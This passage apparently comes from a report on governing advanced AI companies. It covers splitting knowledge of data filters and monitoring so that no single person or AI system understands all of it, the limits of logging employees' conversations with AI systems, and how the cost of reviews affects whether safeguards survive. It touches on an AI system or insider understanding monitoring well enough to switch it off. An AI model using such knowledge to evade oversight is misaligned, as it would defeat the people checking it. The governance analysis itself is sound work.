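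Companies can also keep secrets by dividing knowledge among teams so that, for example, nobody who helps filter training data understands all the filters. Banerjee and Aarne warn that this slows the work and gives more power to the few people who understand the whole process. The AI Futures Project suggests that ideally no single person or AI system should understand all of a company's monitoring. That would make it harder to switch off all the monitoring, but also harder for anyone to tell the board whether it works.

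The AI Futures Project also wants tamper-proof oversight of every employee at the most advanced companies. The company head could use the resulting records against ordinary staff, who would be most of the people watched. A log of all their conversations with AI systems would show her, for example, which engineer had asked how to contact a regulator. The board should therefore limit detailed logging to sensitive actions, such as retraining a model or using one without safeguards, and should require the auditor's approval before managers can search the logs.

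Extra reviews also slow research. Suppose 400 researchers each make two changes a day and a second person spends 15 minutes reviewing each change. The reviews take 200 hours a day, or the full-time work of 25 people. If the company requires a second review only for the 20 changes a day that affect final training data or a released model, the reviews take five hours a day. Forethought expects that leaders will find it harder to justify removing safeguards that impose little burden. A company head could easily cite the 200 hours as a reason to abolish the reviews, but the directors would have good reason to question her if she tried to abolish the five-hour version.
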